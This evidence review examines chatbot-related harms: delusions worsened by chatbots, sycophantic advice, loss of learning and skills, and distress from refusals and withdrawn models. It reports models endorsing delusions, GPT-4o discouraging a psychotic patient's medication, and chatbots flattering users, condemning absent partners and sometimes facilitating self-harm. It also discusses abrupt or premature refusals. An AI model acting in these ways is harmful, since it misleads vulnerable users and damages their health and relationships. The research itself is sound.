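Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a simulated man who gradually becomes psychotic. Psychology students rated when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o began on day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant began on day 7 but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never recognised the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised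 it on day 3 and told him to stop talking to it, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. A chatbot that reacts so early would probably send away many people who are only tired and stressed. Each model had just one conversation, so the exact days could easily differ if the test were repeated.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 users in growing distress, each with and without a delusion. The newer commercial models GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. The open models often detected distress but failed to act on it once the user gave it a delusional meaning, such as a spiritual reason for self-harm. Telling them to assess distress first did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions, but telling them to look for delusions, with guidance on how to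 respond, helped. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly found that delusional language in simulated dialogues grew less when the chatbot took account of a running score of it. Testing for distress therefore can't replace testing for delusions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians grading replies in difficult mental health conversations also found progress, with 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across the sensitive topics OpenAI tested, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

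### What hospital records show

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, then searched the centre's records from December 2022 to April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of mental health patients, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read what remained. In 28 cases they judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis:

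28 / 215,712 = 0.013%.

The denominator is everyone who received mental health care at the centre, including people with mild anxiety, not just patients with psychosis or those who used chatbots. Bergson and colleagues obscure this by calling the estimate "conditional on" a psychosis diagnosis, which only the 28 were required to have. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. If 5% of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, it would be 0.26%. The researchers also say their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but that figure is five times as large and describes ChatGPT's users in a single week.

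Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. Early psychosis may be a particularly vulnerable time. But clinicians tend to ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may have heard about chatbot use more often from these patients.

Someone having a first episode of psychosis may already have had other psychiatric problems. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The raters thought that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, the AI had become the object of the delusion. All but four cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits that model's reputation for flattery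 but also fits the growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness of it.

The Danish study, led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova reports that a search of their notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings found 126 patients. The researchers judged that 38 of them had possibly come to harm, including 11 (about 0.02% of all patients in the study) whose delusions got worse. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and five involved an eating disorder. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

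Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the notes probably did miss many. But some of the 38 might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot, so the true number of people harmed could be higher or lower than 38.

### One well-documented case

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of what the chatbot wrote, which the record studies lacked. The patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

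The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could easily mistake his experience for a mental health crisis. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic he had been prescribed, and he cited its advice when refusing it. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered over the following weeks.

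Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative. His recovery doesn't show which was the cause, because he also slept, took olanzapine for a time and stopped using psychedelics. The most specific sign of harm from the chatbot is his refusal of treatment, which he linked to it. Even that link is uncertain, because he refused olanzapine again after his carers had restricted his access to ChatGPT. He thinks psychosis made him vulnerable and technology made him more so.

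The report is still valuable because it records the drugs, the lost sleep and the chatbot's tempering advice. Chung and colleagues found that press accounts rarely include such details.

### What 560,000 people a week means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes. This gives

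800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each group is 1.2 million people, and the two overlap.

A product with so many users would have hundreds of thousands with severe mental illness even if it affected nobody's health. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia and about one in 200 has bipolar disorder, the illness that most often involves mania. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 2.7 million would have schizophrenia and 4 million would have bipolar disorder. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is about a twelfth of those two groups combined.

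The two figures measure different things. Most people with these illnesses are not in crisis in a given week, and those who are may not show it in a chat. People can also have psychotic symptoms without either diagnosis. But if one in twelve people with these illnesses showed signs in an average week, OpenAI would get its 0.07% even if ChatGPT had not caused or worsened any cases.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 240,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania and the detector caught 80% of them, or 192,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.046% of everyone else, that would add about 368,000 people. Only about a third of the 560,000 flagged users would be real cases.

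The figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, people whose messages the detector misread, and perhaps some whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor, so it is not a count of people harmed by AI. The number harmed could also be higher than the figure, because someone whose delusion grew over months might never write a message that the detector recognised.

### Causing, worsening or accompanying

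A chatbot causes an illness if the person would have stayed well without it. It worsens an illness if existing symptoms become stronger, last longer or go untreated because of the chatbot. It merely accompanies an illness if the illness would have taken the same course anyway.

When chatbot use accompanies a delusion, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the chatbot caused harm. Heavy use can be a symptom, since people in a manic episode often talk for hours to anyone who will listen. Technology can also be the subject of a delusion without causing it. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

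For an individual patient, the most useful evidence would be a complete, dated chat log and an account from someone who knew them before they used the chatbot. If the delusion was already there before the first conversation, the chatbot did not cause it. If a vague suspicion turned into a detailed plot soon after the chatbot supplied the details, it becomes more plausible that the chatbot made the delusion worse. Improvement after the patient stopped using the chatbot would also be some evidence that it contributed, but patients nearly always start medication or catch up on sleep in the same week, which could also explain the improvement.

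To show that chatbots cause new illness, researchers would need to compare very large groups. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to a 2019 pooled estimate by Jongsma and colleagues. If chatbots raised this rate by a tenth, a study would have to follow roughly six million users and six million comparable non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a national health system or a company with hundreds of millions of users could do that. A company could release a less sycophantic model in some regions a few months before others, and health authorities could compare admissions between regions.

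Worsening is much easier to study, because relapse is common among people who have already had psychosis. Researchers could ask several hundred patients about their chatbot use every month and see whether it predicts relapse after accounting for sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms. They could also offer a randomly chosen half of the patients help with limiting late-night use.

### Evidence level

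There is level 1 evidence that sycophantic chatbots make people more confident in their own beliefs, but greater confidence is very different from delusion.

The claim that chatbots worsen delusions in some vulnerable people is at level 3. It rests on chat logs, case reports and two studies of hospital records. The record studies don't reach level 2 because neither compared the later health of similar patients who did and did not use chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. When Diel and colleagues reviewed the field, they found only seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual, so most of the useful data is very recent.

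The claim that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people also has level 3 evidence, but from far fewer cases, such as the three at Vanderbilt. The level 3 evidence for harm from reassurance seeking comes from a handful of patients with OCD.

People can lose their jobs, their families and sometimes their lives because of delusions, and testers can already check whether a chatbot endorses delusions. This justifies a separate category for such endorsement now, with a review date, even though it is still unclear whether chatbots cause delusions.

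## Weakened judgement, skills and relationships

Harms to judgement, skills and relationships can draw less attention than delusions, which usually alarm somebody. A man who leaves his partner because a chatbot called her a narcissist may be grateful for the advice, and his decision may not worry anyone else. A student who hands in perfect homework but learns nothing from it has no reason to complain. Because people may not notice such harms, or may even like what causes them, researchers look for them in conversation logs and experiments.

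### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

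Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about wildlife, which would distort her value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she might send because she is short of time. That would distort her action, even though she still knows the facts and what she values.

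The researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did. They chose this measure because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did after logging off. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, so they could always act against the patient's interests, but most doctors don't.

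One language model screened out conversations with malicious users and irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user who regretted following the chatbot's advice.

| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
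| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% for each |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health or about society and culture | About 5% for each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

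Severe disempowerment potential of each kind therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations. The 8% figure is much higher partly because it includes moderate cases, such as a user who repeatedly asks the chatbot whether they are a good person. It does not mean Claude disempowers 8% of people who ask about their relationships.

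These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. The model rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in every 3,000 conversations it assessed, 500 of those ratings would be errors. Actual distortion could also be more common than measured, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

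When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily and seldom by inventing facts. These beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In some conversations about romance, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told users to leave. In others, it wrote whole messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait. Some users sent the messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

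The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would probably have missed Daniel, the invented user whose chatbot helped him avoid his friends. Their scale rates help with a low-stakes task, such as a polite excuse for missing one quiz, as "none".

### Why people approve of these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This was true even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got a thumbs up much less often than average, probably because those signs often included regret.

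To check whether training would reward disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model of the kind used in training to select among the answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so this particular model neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

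Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge several innocent explanations for high approval. People may want to defer to someone, as patients do to doctors, which is not harmful in itself. Users rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less directive one. A woman who asks for help with a break-up message may also like the result because it expresses exactly what she meant.

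The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to the models. Users may have become more comfortable sharing their troubles. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about mistakes, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample. A shift towards personal topics can't be the full explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too.

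### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Experiments can show whether sycophantic advice changes people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

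The 51% figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because every post had the same right answer and a model answering at random would have scored 50%. Telling flattery from poor judgement would also require posts by people who had behaved well.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and sent a chatbot eight messages about it. The table compares participants who got sycophantic advice with those who got critical advice.

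| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. The tone of the reply and its supposed author made no significant difference to either outcome. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with three-quarters of the others.

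The main weakness is that the experiment compared flattery with condemnation. In the live chat, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore have arisen because the critical chatbot made people feel guilty. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

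Feeling more certain is also not always a mistake. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels, and a woman who decides not to apologise to a bullying uncle may be right. The researchers measured participants' willingness to make amends straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Warning users may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel, most of them with a banner above the chat. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not significantly change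 how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to laws that rely on a notice.

### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Suppose Anna cancels on her sister's birthday dinner an hour before it starts. A chatbot tells Anna she was right to protect her energy, so she doesn't apologise. Her sister is hurt and stops inviting her. The sister never used the chatbot, so she can't rate its reply, and the company has no record of her side of the story.

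Ifländer and colleagues use Cheng and colleagues' results to argue that sycophantic chatbots can harm third parties in this way. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies in those experiments were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some contrary evidence from an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one is fairer than comparing it with a condemning one, but the experiment measured blame rather than willingness to apologise. Flattery might make Anna feel better about herself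 without making her angrier with her sister.

None of these experiments surveyed the other people in the quarrels. Researchers could recruit pairs of flatmates who had recently argued, let one flatmate in each pair discuss the argument with a chatbot, and ask the other a week later whether they had received an apology.

Relationships can also suffer without a quarrel. In their main trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as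 to ask close friends and family.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly leads them to judge their friends by a higher standard. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that making someone close to them understand would take more effort. The effects were small, and the trial focused on doubtful decisions, where flattery is likely to matter most. The trial also can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse for social satisfaction than no chatbot, because participants without a chatbot did not answer the weekly questions.

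Many people would choose the sycophantic version anyway. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The trial lasted only three weeks, and habits can last much longer. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users, the people who had used chatbots most intensively were the most likely to still be using them a year later. Whether they used them for companionship made no significant difference.

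### Failing to learn and losing a skill

A pupil who lets a chatbot do her fractions may never learn them, while an accountant who relies on AI summaries for years may lose the ability to read a balance sheet. Most experiments test for something like the pupil's failure to learn, and many do so within minutes.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more with no help. The AI group solved 71% of the last three, and the group without AI solved 77%. An earlier experiment found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded people who couldn't solve the easy problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers. The largest experiment avoided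 this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available.

The researchers also report that AI use made people give up more easily. In the larger experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the other group 7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the ones who asked for answers may already have been less motivated.

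Nobody in these experiments suffered a lasting loss of skill. The AI group had practised less, and some participants may not have wanted to make the effort because they earned nothing extra for correct answers.

The evidence from schools covers longer periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better during maths practice but worse afterwards without it. A tutoring version that guided students largely prevented the later drop. The paper also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell.

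*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of students solving maths problems. After the release of ChatGPT, students who worked unsupervised got faster at the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, but supervised students did not. Students also remembered less of this material in later supervised tests. AI use is the most likely explanation, although the researchers inferred it from the students' speed and did not observe it.

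Other experiments have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it, and were still slightly ahead a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that people did worse after losing access to an AI assistant, and those with less education did modestly better. Together, the studies suggest that AI reduces learning mainly when it replaces practice, and can help when it explains the material.

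The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Gerlich in which people who used AI more scored lower on critical-thinking tests. This could mean AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers said AI shifted their effort from analysing problems to managing the AI's output. That may be a loss, but checking that output well also requires critical thought.

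More direct evidence of lost skill comes from software that reads medical images. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it than they had before. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as largely correlational, and it may not apply to chatbots. A better study would test office workers before their employer introduced AI, give it to a random half, and test everyone without it a year later. It should then give them a few weeks to practise and test them again, because lost skills may come back quickly.

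### When losing a skill is harmless

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, make judgements that reflect their values, or act on those values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because they still know where they are and can go where they want.

By this standard, a plumber who can no longer write a formal letter without AI has probably lost very little. The loss is important when a father can't tell whether his daughter is upset until a chatbot has analysed her messages. Even if the chatbot is usually right, he also needs to be able to tell when they are together, such as at dinner.

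The standard leaves out skills that people need when a tool fails. Suppose a nurse relies on software to calculate doses and can no longer spot one that is ten times too high. Her beliefs and values may be unaffected, but a patient could die if the software makes a mistake. A taxonomy should therefore record a lost skill as a harm only if the person needs it for their own judgement or can't safely do without it when the tool is wrong or unavailable.

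### Can anyone observe affective self-alienation?

Some researchers worry that chatbots could change people's feelings as well as their skills. Ifländer and colleagues define affective self-alienation as the gradual estrangement of a person's emotional responses from her own history of caring about things. Her feelings come to reflect the system's influence but still seem to be her own.

They compare this to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people stop wanting what they can't have. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say she has no interest in it. Ifländer and colleagues argue that AI could have a deeper effect by changing feelings directly. Because emotions help determine what people notice, someone who has stopped caring about a thing may also stop noticing its absence.

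Suppose Marta used to miss her brother if they hadn't spoken for a week. After a year of nightly conversations with an AI companion, she no longer misses him, and she thinks she has become more independent. The companion may have weakened her attachment to him, but she may also have matured, or her brother may have become tiresome.

Researchers could observe part of this by testing how people react to a set of stories about friends and family, randomly assigning each person to one of a few chatbots for several months, and then repeating the test. If the groups came to react differently, the chatbots must have caused the difference, even if nobody had noticed a change. Diaries from before the trial and interviews with relatives could help show what had changed.

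Such a trial could not show that the new feelings were less authentic than the old ones. Good friends, novels and therapy also reshape people's feelings, often for the better. One possible test is to show Marta her old diary, explain how the chatbot influenced her, and ask whether she is content with the change. If she is horrified, there is good reason to call the change a harm. Contentment would count against calling it one, unless the contentment is itself treated as a symptom.

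Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction, which is perhaps the closest existing evidence that chatbots can estrange people from what they care about. It suggests that a chatbot can change how people feel about their friends within weeks. But it was a small change in answers to one survey question, and does not show that anyone became estranged.

### Self-image and sense of purpose

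The same three-week trial found no clear evidence that constant praise inflated people's view of themselves. The sycophantic group did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did, and they were no less humble about their opinions. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above people they knew, but it could easily have been chance.

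AI may also make people feel less capable or less needed. An illustrator who sees a chatbot produce in seconds what takes her a week may wonder what her training was for. Chandra and colleagues' survey includes reports of existential crisis and lost individuality. The illustrator's loss may be real, but a better reply would not prevent it, because the chatbot has not treated her badly.

### Evidence levels

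The level 1 evidence covers only short-term effects.

| Harm | Level | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic advice makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends | 1 | How much of the effect remains against a neutral chatbot, and whether people act on it |
| A sycophantic chatbot lowers satisfaction with other people | 1 | Whether the effect lasts beyond three weeks |
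| Getting answers from AI worsens performance just afterwards | 1 | Whether it lasts, and how far it depends on the way people use AI |
| Students who use AI learn less over months or years | 2 | Whether other changes explain some of the decline |
| Chatbots distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions | 3 | How often this happens, especially for value judgements |
| Chatbots damage the lives of people who never used them | 3 | How those people describe what happened |
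| Chatbots weaken critical thinking or existing skills in adults | 3 | Whether AI is the cause, and whether practice restores the skills |
| AI takes away people's sense of purpose | 3 | How common this is, and how long it lasts |
| Chatbots estrange people from their own feelings | 4 | Whether it happens, and what would count as evidence against it |
| Flattery inflates people's self-image | 4, with a three-week trial finding no significant effect | Whether longer use has an effect |

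## Distress from refusals, safety messages and withdrawn models

A taxonomy that covers only bad output, such as flattery, pleading and endorsed delusions, cannot record the distress people report when a safeguard works as intended or when a company replaces one model with another. AILuminate's judges look for hazardous content, so a chatbot that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would get the top grade. When a company withdraws a model, there is no reply to judge. To record these cases, a taxonomy has to count a company's product decisions as behaviour, alongside what the chatbot writes.

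### When a supportive conversation stops

Suppose Tom has spent an hour telling a chatbot about his divorce, and it has answered warmly. Then he writes that some mornings he would rather not wake up. If the chatbot refuses to go on, he loses the help he was getting. If it sends a stock message with a crisis line number, it offers him another kind of help, but he may feel dismissed. It might also continue in a suddenly formal tone because the provider has passed the conversation to another model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could make such a switch during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen.

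Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare it to the harm of ending therapy without a transition, which counts as abandonment, though they accept that a chatbot has none of a therapist's professional duties. Their main example is a post on the social media app RedNote. The user who wrote it had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated warning about trauma and self-harm cut the conversation short, leaving the user distressed and isolated.

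Ni and Yang's paper is a viewpoint and contains no new data. One post can show that an interruption hurt somebody, but not how often this happens, how long the hurt lasts or what the chatbot would have written next. Ni and Yang also suggest that abrupt refusals discourage people from seeking help later, which nobody has tested. The survey by Chandra and colleagues adds some similar accounts under the code "denial of service". Ni and Yang's observation that safety research measures whether models refuse, but rarely examines how they do it, is better supported.

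Many people who get a crisis message are in no danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others, so about seven in eight messages would go to the wrong person. Most people flagged by mistake would presumably be annoyed for a minute, which is too little to count as psychological harm.

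### The end of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Around that time, Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, asked 58 of its users open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that users had a few days' warning, enough to say goodbye. They knew the companion wasn't a person, but told Banks that their feelings about the connection were real.

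According to Syracuse University, where Banks works, the shutdown left a few users merely disappointed and others deeply distraught. *From Reliance to Overreliance* notes that some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. Banks recruited them through an online forum, so strongly attached users were probably the most likely to answer. The study can't show how long the users' grief lasted or how it compared with their distress before the shutdown.

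A companion can also change so much that users feel they have lost it. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes two studies of the aftermath. On Reddit, a larger share of posts were negative for almost a month. In a survey, users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is a correlation, and users who already felt low may have been more likely to feel that their companion had changed.

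De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, also asked users to imagine losses. Users expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and they expected to mourn only a pet more. But imagined grief is a weak guide to what people feel when a loss occurs.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored the model within days of removing it. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

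*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for instance by describing it as a lost friend, and about 13% concerned work or other practical uses. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The link with rights claims isn't very surprising, because the study counted demands for choice as claims about rights.

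The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai points out that people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief or outrage. Wu collected far more posts (61,846 original posts up to March 2026) and found that many were about how OpenAI managed the change and whether the new model was an adequate replacement.

Both studies measure protest, but the size of the campaign is a poor guide to how many people the withdrawal harmed. A novelist who wants her old writing tool back may post every day without being distressed, and a man who grieves for his AI companion may never post.

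### Measured distress

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, come closer to measuring distress. They compiled 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or ended an AI companion, including GPT-4o's withdrawal. Fifteen of the changes were at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 cases they had enough data to compare Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after, 7.1 million in all. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, their model was

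log-odds of distress on day *t* = baseline + trend × *t* + control forums + *D* × (*θ* + *ψ* × *t*),

where *D* is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards. *θ* is the immediate jump and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend. The control forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help to allow for events that affected everyone. For suicidal expression *θ* was 0.109, and e^0.109 is about 1.115, a rise of 11.5% in the odds.

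| Sign of distress | Immediate rise in odds, average case | Extra rise if the change removed something the relationship relied on | Extra rise if the company offered no help with the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear effect |
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear effect |
| Loneliness | No clear effect | 35.2% | 49.2% |
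| Depression | No clear effect | 9.7% | 7.7% |

A rise in odds can sound larger than it is. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before a change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. The estimates are also imprecise. The true figure behind the 45.6% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 91%, and the range for the 11.5% estimate just includes zero. Stress began to ease within the two weeks.

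Do and colleagues measured language in whole communities and warn against reading the results as changes in individuals' mental health. The share of distressed posts would rise if unhappy users posted more and contented ones stayed away, even if nobody felt worse. Even this study doesn't completely separate distress from protest, because its classifiers rely on words and short phrases and might mistake an angry post about a company that "killed" a companion for a sign of personal crisis.

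### The case for interrupting

A conversation that feels supportive may still harm the user. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot sometimes encouraged or facilitated self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts. A blunt refusal then could have protected some of these users, even if it felt hurtful.

The case for withdrawing GPT-4o is similar. In Moore and colleagues' later tests, it produced delusional content far more often than GPT-5.4, so keeping it available to spare attached users distress would have left them with the riskier model. Wu notes that OpenAI counted reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5.

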